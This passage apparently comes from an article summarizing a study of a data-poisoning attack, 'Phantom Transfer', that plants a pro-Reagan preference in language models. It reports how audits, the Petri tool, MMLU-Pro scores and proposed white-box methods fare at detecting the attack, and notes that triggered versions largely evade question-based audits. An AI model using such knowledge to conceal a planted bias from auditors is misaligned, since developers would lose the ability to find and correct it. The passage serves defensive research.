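Draganov and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on data filters alone. They propose tracking where data comes from, examining the dataset as a whole and auditing the model after training. They also recommend white-box methods, which use the model's internal activations.

Their evidence for audits is mixed. In audits that asked direct questions such as "What's your favorite thing?", a GPT-5 judge flagged 100% of the evaluations of models with the ordinary pro-Reagan attack, but also 30% of the evaluations of a clean model, so a developer would have to investigate many false alarms. Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another, gave the poisoned and clean models similar scores. Audits that supplied the beginning of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", had mixed results. Direct questions and supplied beginnings both worked substantially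 worse on the version of the attack with a trigger, presumably because the auditor has to mention Reagan to see the behavior.

Benchmark scores might sometimes have revealed the poisoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on clean data from Gemma-3 and between 23% and 36% after training on the poisoned versions. The difference was much smaller when GPT-4.1 trained on its own data. It scored 77% with clean data and between 71% and 81% with poisoned data, even though it named three of the four targets at least 90% of the time after poisoning.

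The white-box proposals include giving auditing agents access to the model's internals, comparing activations before and after fine-tuning, and analyzing which concepts the training data encourages. Draganov and colleagues cite other work on the last two but didn't test any of the three against Phantom Transfer. Comparing activations wouldn't require the poisoned examples to form a separate group, because it measures a change in the model as a whole. A developer could use it to learn that the model had acquired an unwanted preference, but not to identify which training examples to remove.
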